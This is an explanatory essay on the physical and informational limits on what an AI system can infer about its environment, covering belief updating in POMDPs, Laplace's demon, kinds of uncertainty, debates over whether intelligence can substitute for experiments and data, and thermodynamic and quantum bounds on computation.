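# Physical and informational limits on what AI can work out about its environment

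## What it takes to reason about an environment

An AI system that predicts or acts in the world must infer the state of its environment from its sensors and other inputs, using a computer of finite size. Physical limits restrict how much it can compute and how finely it can measure, while informational limits restrict what anyone could conclude from the available data, however long they thought. Both affect what could be done by a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI will stall near human level, but they describe a superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The limits they list range from the speed of light to ignorance of the facts. They concede that one can rarely tell from the list whether a particular feat, such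 as curing ageing, is possible.

### From observation to action

The environment is the part of the world that a system tries to predict or act on. The environment's state is a full description of it at one moment. An observation is sensor data about that state, usually with gaps and noise.

Suppose a robot with one camera must find a missing person in an office building. The state includes the floor plan, the furniture, and the positions of the robot and the person, but the camera shows only part of one room. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) studies a closely related task, in which a robot searches for victims in an indoor space without a map and has to work out its own position from noisy measurements as it moves.

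Since no single image reveals the state, the robot keeps what engineers call a belief, a probability for each possible state given everything it has seen and done so far. It also needs an internal model with two parts: how the state changes (a person who can walk may change rooms) and what the camera would show in each state. The robot then goes round a loop. It predicts how the state may have changed, takes an image, corrects the belief, and picks an action, which changes the state again. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), build their account of internal models on this loop, whose formal name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. One line of arithmetic does the updating:

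new belief in s′ ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into s′, and O(o | s′) is the probability of observation o if the true state is s′. Suppose the person is equally likely to be in any of four rooms and stays put, and when the robot looks into the person's room, its camera misses them one time in five. The robot looks into room A and sees nobody, which had a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.80. The probability that the person is in room A therefore falls from 25% to (0.25 × 0.2)/0.80, or about 6%, and the probability for each other room rises to about 31%, so the robot should check another room next. It can also delete the image, because an exact belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to choosing the best next action, a standard result that *Belief-State Engine* (2026) restates.

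Real systems have no exact beliefs or models. Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that they cannot have them, because anything physical has finite memory, computing power and capacity to exchange information with the outside. It therefore cannot hold a one-to-one copy of the world and must use a simplified one.

### Three shortages

The robot can fail for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

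Even when a robot's images contain all the information it needs, it may have too little computing power to work through the possibilities in time. To track one person in 20 rooms, it needs 20 probabilities. Ten people can be arranged in those rooms in 20¹⁰ ways, about ten trillion, and to track them exactly the robot must store a probability for every arrangement and update them all after each image. Planning makes this worse, because with four possible moves at each step, there are about a trillion ways to make the next 20 moves. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) handles the same growth in a household robot by splitting the job between a planner that decides the order of the search and another that steers.

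Sensors may also miss or blur the state, for example because a desk hides part of the floor or the lights are off. *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the set of all complete scenes compatible with the images so far to determine what a partial view supports. A claim is settled if it holds in every one of those scenes or in none. If a photograph shows two cups on a table and a large object blocks part of the surface, it is settled that there are at least two cups, but not that there are exactly two. Another image can only shrink the set, and a repeat of an old image leaves it unchanged. The four-room sum above assumes that the camera's misses are random. If they are, a second look into room A cuts the probability that the person is there from 6% to about 1%. If the camera missed the person because of the desk, more looks from the same doorway don't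 change the probability, but a look from behind the desk settles whether the person is there.

Poor sensors do not account for all of a model's errors, though, because it can also reason badly about what they show. Wang and colleagues tested models on 5,000 questions whose correct answers already allow for the hidden regions. Their own model got 64% exactly right, and the same underlying model with ordinary question-and-answer training got 39%. Better reasoning from the same pictures would fix most of those errors.

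The last thing the robot may lack is context, meaning facts about a particular situation that a task depends on and that general knowledge does not supply. For example, the person may have left by a side door before the search began, and a colleague across the street may know this. A sharper camera or a faster processor would not help the robot. The side door and the space behind the desk are both unobserved, but in practice the robot can see where its view of the room is blocked, while it may find nothing in the building to suggest that there is a colleague to ask.

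In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used three urns to show how knowing more facts changes the probability a person should assign. One urn holds only black balls, the other two hold only white, and someone is about to draw from urn C. Suppose three people reason perfectly about these urns but know different facts. The first knows only what is described here and should give black a probability of one third. The second also knows that urn A holds white balls and should say one half. The third knows that A and B both hold white balls and can be certain that the ball will be black.

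### Laplace's intelligence

The same essay contains the best-known picture of a reasoner with no shortages at all. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. For it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers call it Laplace's demon. (In Newton's mechanics it would need every velocity as well, an omission that *Strong Determinism* (2022) corrects.)

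Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, divide the demon's powers into three. Computational omniscience is the ability to calculate any future state arbitrarily fast. Observational omniscience is exact knowledge of the initial condition, the state from which the calculation starts. Dynamical omniscience is knowledge of the true law by which one state leads to the next. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, divides Laplace's passage in nearly the same way, into a computation problem, a data problem and a modelling problem.

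Too little computation violates the assumption of computational omniscience. A weak camera violates the assumption of observational omniscience, and so does missing context, such as a side door out of view. Laplace's intelligence would see the door because it observes the whole universe. Missing context can also undermine the dynamical assumption, because where a frightened person goes next depends on facts about that person that no general law contains.

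Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence, and he used probability to deal with the remaining ignorance. Lawrence therefore calls the demon a straw man. That seems slightly too strong, since Laplace also described astronomy as a faint version of this intelligence and the search for truth as a movement towards it. Salganik (2024), in *Killing Laplace's Demon*, a note for a university course, makes the more practical objection that real forecasters are so far from perfect data, perfect laws and infinite computing that the demon gives them the wrong intuition about what is predictable. The demon is indeed useless as a guide to how good forecasts will be, but it is still a handy checklist of what a perfect forecast would take.

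The checklist is also stricter than most tasks require. The robot needs to identify the right room, but not the position of every atom in it. Li's example of a world that permits simplification is a gas, whose expansion physicists can predict without following individual particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* makes the wider point that determinism and predictability are separate properties. In a fully determined world, tiny errors can grow until a finite forecaster can no longer predict what will happen (chaos), and parts of an undetermined world can be highly predictable.

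### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Uncertainty is reducible if more data or better reasoning would remove it, and irreducible if it would remain however good the data and reasoning were. The robot's uncertainty about whether the person is in room 12 is reducible, since the robot can go and look. Uncertainty about when a given radioactive atom will decay is irreducible, on the standard reading of quantum mechanics. The machine-learning literature calls roughly these two kinds of uncertainty epistemic and aleatoric.

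*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some uncertainty remains after any amount of one kind of data but shrinks immediately with another kind. The same construction applies to the building. Suppose that a coin toss before the search decided whether everyone in the west wing would have a habit of hiding under desks or in cupboards, and that nine in ten of them keep to the habit. People in the east wing choose between desk and cupboard at random, regardless of the toss. The robot has searched only the east wing and must now predict where the next person in the west wing will be.

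Its uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. By Young's formulas, about 0.53 of that bit is uncertainty about the habit, and about 0.47 comes from the one person in ten who ignores it. A million finds in the east wing change neither figure, because they give no information about the coin toss. Ten finds in the west wing reduce the 0.53 to below 0.01 but leave the 0.47 unchanged. Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without saying which data a system can collect, and that "gather more of the same" and "gather something else" should have separate names. In everyday cases of missing context, only gathering something else helps.

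Even the 0.47 may not be strictly irreducible. If, for example, the people who ignore the habit are the ones too tall for a cupboard, a record of heights would remove part of it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can lower uncertainty that previously counted as irreducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that a richer model may be able to track what another model treats as noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends replacing the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" with an explicit account of how the data arise. The distinction is still worth keeping, but a claim that uncertainty is irreducible usually means that it is irreducible with these measurements and this kind of model. Such a claim is only as strong as the argument that no others are available.

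### Hard limits and costs

No system can pass a hard limit, whatever its intelligence or budget, while a practical obstacle shrinks with better methods or more money. People often confuse the two, and the robot's planning problem shows how easily this happens.

*Belief-State Engine* gives the standard results on finding the best possible plan in a POMDP. If the task has no end, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve it correctly in every case. This limit would apply to a superintelligence too. If the number of steps is fixed, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. No fast general method is known, but nobody has proved that none exists. A rescue robot's task ends when its battery runs out, if not before, so the undecidability result does not apply to it. The robot also needs only a good plan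 for the building it is in, not the best possible plan for the hardest building anyone could design.

If the robot treats the ten people as independent of one another, it can keep ten separate lists of 20 probabilities, or 200 numbers instead of ten trillion. *Multi-Resolution POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in 3D* (2020) relies on this simplification, which makes the belief grow in proportion to the number of objects rather than exponentially. However, the robot will then reason badly about people who hide together. Other planners sample a few thousand possible futures and ignore the rest. In *POMDP-based object search with growing state space and hybrid action domain* (2026), an improved planner found objects in simulation faster and more reliably than its rivals. All the planners had the same computing budget and perception system, so the gains came from the planning method. Genewein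 and colleagues point out that approximation could help a superintelligence too, since results on computational difficulty usually describe the worst case, and approximate solutions often do well with far less computation.

The limits set by sensors and context depend on whether the AI can gather more information. If two states of the building would produce identical images, no amount of intelligence can tell them apart from those images alone, but opening a door or making a phone call may distinguish them with little effort. The limit is absolute only if the fact left no trace that anyone can still reach, or if physics rules out the measurement. Physics also limits computing hardware, but those limits are far above what a search robot needs.

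### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems that nobody has built. David Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that no predictor inside the universe can answer every question about it, whatever its computing power. Such a proof doesn't show whether anybody needs the unanswerable questions answered. Anyone applying it also has to check that its assumptions hold in the case at hand.

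In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true state and the true law, and can remove a reasoner's abilities one at a time. Frigg and colleagues simulated a fish population under a true law and under a model whose error in a single week was never more than 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both runs began from the same 1,024 starting points, so any difference between them came from the model's error. After eight simulated weeks, the two sets of forecasts hardly overlapped. This shows that a small error in a model can ruin a forecast, but not how often that happens outside simulations.

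In prediction contests about real outcomes, the organisers give every team the same data and withhold the answers. If many teams using different methods all do poorly, the data probably do not contain the answer. This is how Salganik interprets the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives turn out. The inference is never certain, because someone may find a better method after the contest closes.

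Trials and field data come closest to answering the question that users of AI care about. A hospital or a software firm can supply a missing piece of information in some cases, withhold it in others, and measure the difference in results. That difference measures how useful the information was to the people or AI systems that took part, in that workplace. It does not set an upper bound on what a more capable system could do without the information, and AI improves so quickly that a failure recorded in 2024 may reflect a weakness developers have since fixed.

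## Arguments over whether intelligence can replace data, experiments and time

Writers have argued for decades about how much data, experimentation and time a sufficiently intelligent system would still need. Some steps in their arguments are mathematics or definitions, which hold for any AI. Others are empirical, so only observation can settle them. Most of the disagreement is about the empirical steps.

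### Experiments that take calendar time

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". He argues against the Singularity, the idea that machines smarter than humans would improve themselves and then quickly solve every remaining technical problem. In one version that he quotes, a new AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and has a working nanodevice two days later. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appears.

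Kelly uses ageing as an example. Nobody knows how cells age, and he thinks that nobody could work it out from the existing literature, however clever they were. Only experiments can supply the missing facts, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells grow at their own pace. An AI that thought instantly would still have to wait for the results. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly argues that simulating cells instead of growing them would not remove the wait, because somebody would have to check the simulation against real cells.

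It is well established that cells grow slowly. The claim that the existing literature doesn't contain the answer is also empirical, but it is much less certain, because nobody knows what a far better reader would find there. The argument also leaves out problems that need no new facts, such as those in mathematics, where AI has already proved results that humans had tried and failed to prove. Genewein and colleagues mention the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

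Kelly (2017) later listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and saw no evidence for any of them. The last was that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, also on The Technium, argues that intelligence needs context as well as data and experience. But Kelly grants that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, though he never estimates by how much.

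### What a fixed bottleneck costs

Suppose a research project takes ten years. Six of them go on thinking, which includes design, analysis and writing, and four go on eight experiments of six months each, run one after another. If thinking becomes infinitely fast, the project still takes four years, so it goes 2.5 times faster. If thinking becomes only ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 years and goes about 2.2 times faster. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. In general:

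speed-up = 1 / (0.4/k + 0.6/s)

Here s is the factor by which thinking speeds up, and k is the factor by which the total time spent on experiments shrinks. When k = 1, this is Amdahl's law from computer engineering.

The project speeds up much more if better thinking also reduces the number of experiments. If the AI designs them well enough that only four are needed, the project takes two years and goes five times faster. With only two, it takes one year and goes ten times faster. Running all eight experiments in two batches of four would also take one year. The speedup is limited by how many rounds must run one after another because each depends on the results of the last.

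A hundredfold speed-up would mean finishing in about five weeks. One experiment takes longer than that, so no amount of foresight could achieve it without a quicker kind of experiment. The table shows the speed-up for other projects, assuming that thinking takes no time.

| Experiments' share of the original time | Same experiment time | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 20 times | 40 times |
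| 40% | 2.5 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 4.4 times |

The formula is arithmetic, but its two inputs, the share and the saving, are empirical and differ between fields. The share can also change within a field. Human researchers often run an experiment because it takes fewer resources than another month of thought, and they would choose differently if thought took almost none.

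### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of what Kelly says about experiments but still expects AI to make progress in biology about ten times faster. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks how much additional intelligence would help, which economists would call the marginal returns to intelligence. Extra intelligence helps little where something else is scarce, just as more pilots help little when an air force has run out of planes.

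He lists five such things. Cell cultures and animal studies take time because the outside world moves at its own speed. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could not predict them much further ahead than people can now. Human laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow things down. Physical laws set absolute bounds. All but the last of these limits can loosen over time. An AI might help build a bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals.

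Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He bases this on the view that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks talent limits the rate of these discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them, many began as small, poorly funded projects, and some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, an AI could also pursue them in parallel.

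He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years in ten, although both are a hundredfold speed-up. He expects a fixed delay, because some experiments must follow others and each takes a minimum time, but he also expects a great deal of work to be done in parallel. A fixed delay rules out very short projects but does little to limit how much can happen in a decade.

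Better thinking could shorten some experiments, such as clinical trials. Amodei blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, because only a huge study can detect a small benefit. By a standard rule of statistics, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which were highly effective, in nine months. But a strong effect doesn't help when the outcome takes a long time to appear, as with ageing. For such cases Amodei hopes for biomarkers, measurements that would show early whether a treatment works, though whether reliable ones exist also has to be settled by evidence.

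He also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which outdid decades of physical modelling. AlphaFold is evidence against Kelly's claim that thinking about existing data achieves little, although it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

The weak point in Amodei's case is that his examples are all discoveries that succeeded. CRISPR looks overdue in hindsight, but he doesn't count the ideas that looked equally promising and failed in the laboratory. Testing each of those would have taken an AI time too. He calls his figures guesses, and they could also be too low, since nothing in his list shows that finding ways round the obstacles must take years.

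### Whether better software is enough

Sebastian Benthall asks whether an AI could become much better at prediction by rewriting its own software. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, is replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an "intelligence explosion". In Bostrom's model, intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the effort O that goes into improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement R, which he calls recalcitrance:

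dI/dt = O/R

If a smarter system puts in proportionally more effort and R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if R also rises in proportion to intelligence, for example because the easy improvements come first, intelligence grows linearly rather than exploding. The mathematics is right, but only evidence can show how R behaves.

Benthall therefore examines the recalcitrance of one task, prediction, which he takes to be part of intelligence in any domain. His predictor updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the search robot did, and could improve in four ways. It can calculate the rule more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but the prior is by definition what it believes before it sees any data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.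 Finally, it can get more informative data. Benthall sees no upper bound on that improvement, but the system has to interact with the world to collect the data. For example, once the robot has correctly calculated a 6% probability that the person is in room A, it can improve on that estimate by looking again but not by doing better arithmetic.

He concludes that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data to improve its predictions, and that people worried about AI should focus on policy on data access and storage. He concedes that the argument is not decisive.

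The concession is needed because his ceilings come from mathematics and definitions, which do not show how far below those ceilings real systems operate. Real systems use approximations that may have a lot of room for improvement. Genewein and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given performance about threefold a year, a rate that would compound to a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. Human researchers found most of those improvements by running experiments on computers, so this isn't a case of software improving itself in isolation, but it does show that the software of a decade ago was far below its ceiling.

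The point about priors is also weaker in practice. Developers change a model's built-in assumptions, test each version on existing data and keep the best. Benthall could fairly call this learning from data, but it needs no new data. His argument also doesn't apply to an AI that can order laboratory work or buy processors. For such an AI, the question is how much the next useful measurement costs, and Benthall says no one can know this without modelling the environment.

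### How close humans are to the limits

A more general form of the sceptical argument is that predicting further ahead takes exponentially more measurement or computing, partly because small errors grow in chaotic systems, so extra intelligence soon adds little. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala agrees that such limits exist, but replies that this does not imply that humans are anywhere near them, or that AI would take long to overtake humans.

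He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will achieve one's goals. By this definition, a more intelligent system needs less data, so intelligence can replace some data. How much it can replace is an empirical question.

One of Sotala's examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and it was oddly quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He could act on those three cues because he had seen many ordinary kitchen fires. His experience partly made up for how little he had observed of this one, and an AI trained on the records of millions of cases could get by with few observations of a new case in the same way.

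Sotala also cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions in which experts perform well, such as weather forecasting and chess, and others in which they perform badly, such as stockbroking and clinical psychology. Shanteau attributes much of the difference to feedback, since a forecaster soon learns whether it rained. This weakens the more hopeful readings of Sotala's case. If people judge badly in some field because they don't find out when they are wrong, an AI with the same records would have the same trouble until it found better feedback.

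Genewein and colleagues describe a predictor that in theory makes the best possible use of data. It considers every hypothesis a computer could represent and gives simpler ones more weight. No other predictor makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable environments, when those environments are weighted in the same way. No computer can run it, so real systems can only approximate it. People disagree about how closely they could do so. The most optimistic claim is that a few video frames of a falling apple would be enough to arrive at general relativity.

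### Knowledge that nobody has collected

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a different objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was arguing against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. He granted that a planner with all the relevant information would face a problem "purely one of logic", so his objection holds for a planner with any amount of computing power.

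Hayek's argument is about missing context. He claimed that good economic decisions depend on what he called the particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle, a surplus stock, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Different people each know a few of these facts, and the facts keep changing. In his view, statistics cannot convey them to a central planner, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Often a person can use such knowledge only by making the decision or by actively cooperating with whoever does.

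He thought prices solve much of the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal. The price carries very little information, but enough for that decision. An AI that reads prices would get the same limited information, and would still not know local details such as which warehouse has a leaking roof.

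The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI is weakening Hayek's premises. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, say that AI turns more local knowledge into records that a headquarters can copy, including tacit knowledge, the kind people use without being able to put it into words. AI also lets a headquarters process far more of these records at once. In their model, if local managers cannot hand over what they know, a firm does better when they also own the assets that depend on it, as Hayek would expect. If the knowledge can move, central ownership is certain to do better once

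λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of local managers, all assumed alike, and K is the number whose affairs headquarters can process. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could realise alone. Suppose there are 100 managers and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process the affairs of only ten, coordination must multiply the value of extra effort by about 12 to guarantee that central ownership does better. If it can process the affairs of all 100, an increase of about 20% is enough.

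Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence largely from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. These cases show that firms can record some of what Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know. But sales and stock levels are easy to record, because a till tracks them anyway. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that AI still has trouble with rare situations that leave little data, and with decisions that depend on what a person sees or feels on the spot. They expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves, but this is a forecast, not a result of the model.

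Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters often holds the tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. AI could pass it to a local restaurant owner, who might then manage without belonging to a chain. The two sides disagree about who gains when AI makes tacit knowledge portable, but both assume that it can, which Hayek's defenders would question.

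Even if AI can collect local knowledge, people may produce less of it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people whose effort to understand their own situation also adds a little to common knowledge. When AI recommendations replace that effort, that addition is lost too. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how much people stop learning for themselves.

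### Which force wins

Genewein and colleagues accept most of these bottlenecks but still expect AI to pass human level. They point to advantages that grow with computing power. Developers can run an AI faster and copy it together with everything it has learned, and the copies can quickly share new experience with one another. This sharing could ease the shortage of data, since a million copies could collect Hayek's scattered facts while working in different places.

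Their standard for superintelligence is a system that, on virtually any task, outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also finish about ten times sooner. The project described earlier, which spends 40% of its time on experiments, could be finished that quickly only if experimental time fell to a quarter or less of its original length. A system could therefore meet the definition only if experiments are a small part of most tasks, or if better thinking can make most of them unnecessary.

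Genewein and colleagues pair each bottleneck with something that might offset it. Research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But more capable AI may form better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. They do not say which effect is stronger, and they call the importance of every bottleneck an open research question.

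Some of these questions can be tested directly. To check Amodei's claim that existing knowledge already contains many discoveries no one has made yet, researchers could train a model only on biology published before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes, then ask it for promising new tools. The length of its list would matter as much as whether CRISPR was on it, because a laboratory would have spent months testing each wrong suggestion.

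## Limits that physics sets on computing and measuring

An AI runs on a physical machine, which needs energy to operate, space to store information and time to move it. Its sensors can collect only so much light or sound. Physical law limits all of these, even for a superintelligence. Present computers are enormously far below the limits on computing, but present sensors are much closer to theirs, and an ordinary phone camera already reaches two of them.

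### The energy cost of a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer published the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit, a single 0 or 1:

E ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) gives the minimum as 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

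In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd explains why resetting computer memory can produce heat. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. So when a computer resets a memory cell to 0 regardless of what it held, the old value must leave a trace somewhere. If the trace isn't elsewhere in the memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

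Landauer's bound applies only when a computer loses information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output, so the bound sets no minimum on the heat it gives off. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps. A computer could therefore, in principle, run without giving off any heat, but in practice it makes errors, and erasing each wrong bit gives off at least Landauer's minimum heat.

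Today's chips use far more than the minimum. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, the 2026 generation, at 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, a coarse kind that suits many AI models. That works out at 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 25 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. (In 16-bit arithmetic, an operation takes about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules.)

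But one arithmetic operation involves many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a highly efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If every switch erased one bit, the Rubin data centre would still use roughly 8,000 to 800,000 times the minimum. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

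### How much better ordinary chips can get

The way engineers build chips sets a nearer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated it by adding the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. The energy to charge a wire grows with its length and with the square of the voltage, so smaller transistors and lower voltages help, up to a point.

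Sampling many random combinations of plausible values gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. That is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time. The standard deviation is a factor of about five, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising.

Most of the room for efficiency gains remains. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives the power draw of a Rubin chip as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Combined with NVIDIA's speed ratings, this puts the efficiency ceiling 130 to 170 times above Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic and 240 to 310 times above it in 4-bit. Rubin is at most about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Much of the recent gain came from using fewer bits per number, and chips that already use four bits have little left to gain that way.

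Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. A further 200-fold gain would take about 16 years at that rate.

| | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, 4-bit arithmetic | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Estimated ceiling for ordinary chips, 4-bit arithmetic | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer's bound at 300 K, erasing single bits | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |

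The definition of an operation varies between rows, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The figure for the brain comes from Sharma and spans a factor of 100 because researchers disagree about which events in a neuron to count. But the brain shows that physics permits human-level thought on about 20 watts.

The ceiling for ordinary chips applies to digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from the processor and turn the energy of each switch into heat. It isn't a law of nature, and reversible circuits would not be subject to it, but they are very hard to build.

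### How fast a computer can change state

A second family of bounds limits speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system needs a minimum time to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first:

t ≥ h/4E

Here h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. A system that alternates between two states can reach this speed. One that runs through a long sequence of different states, as a useful computer does, takes at least twice as long per step. An extra joule therefore adds at most 3 × 10³³ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise this limit, since each one runs proportionally slower.

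The theorem assumes an isolated system, and it limits computing only if each operation leads to a fully distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a theoretical machine that does not meet the second condition. The machine is in a blend of many stages of the calculation at once, and the blend moves forward like a broad wave. However long the calculation is, the machine passes through only a few fully distinguishable states, so its speed relative to its energy has no upper limit. Jordan concludes that a real limit on computing speed also depends on limits to how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals travel.

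The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a speed limit much earlier. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no computer of mass m can process more than

mc²/h bits per second

or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram. He assumed that the machine uses its entire mass as energy, in accordance with Einstein's E = mc², and that it represents each bit by a step in energy. He then took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot distinguish steps smaller than h/Δt. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, notes that other physicists have largely disputed this argument. Lloyd explains that the principle limits how quickly a system can change, and doesn't set a minimum time for measuring energy. The number survives better than its derivation, because the Margolus–Levitin bound for the same mass is only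 four times higher.

### Storage and distance

Physics does limit how densely matter can hold information. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a bound by considering what happens when an object falls into a black hole. In bits, it is

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E is its total energy, c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. A one-kilogram object in a one-litre sphere could hold no more than about 10⁴² bits. The bound assumes nothing about how the device works, which makes it very general and also very loose. Black holes reach it, but ordinary matter comes nowhere near.

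Engineers already have to design computers around the speed of light. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100's clock, so parts of a computer farther apart than that cannot exchange signals within a tick. Moving data also takes energy. By their figures, fetching one bit from main memory uses over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation.

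A Rubin chip can do about 1,800 4-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* explains that if a program does fewer operations than that per byte fetched, memory limits its speed and faster arithmetic doesn't help.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined such bounds to find the limits of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, this "ultimate laptop" could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Its memory is much smaller than Bekenstein's bound because Lloyd assumes the litre is filled with radiation, whose storage capacity he can calculate.

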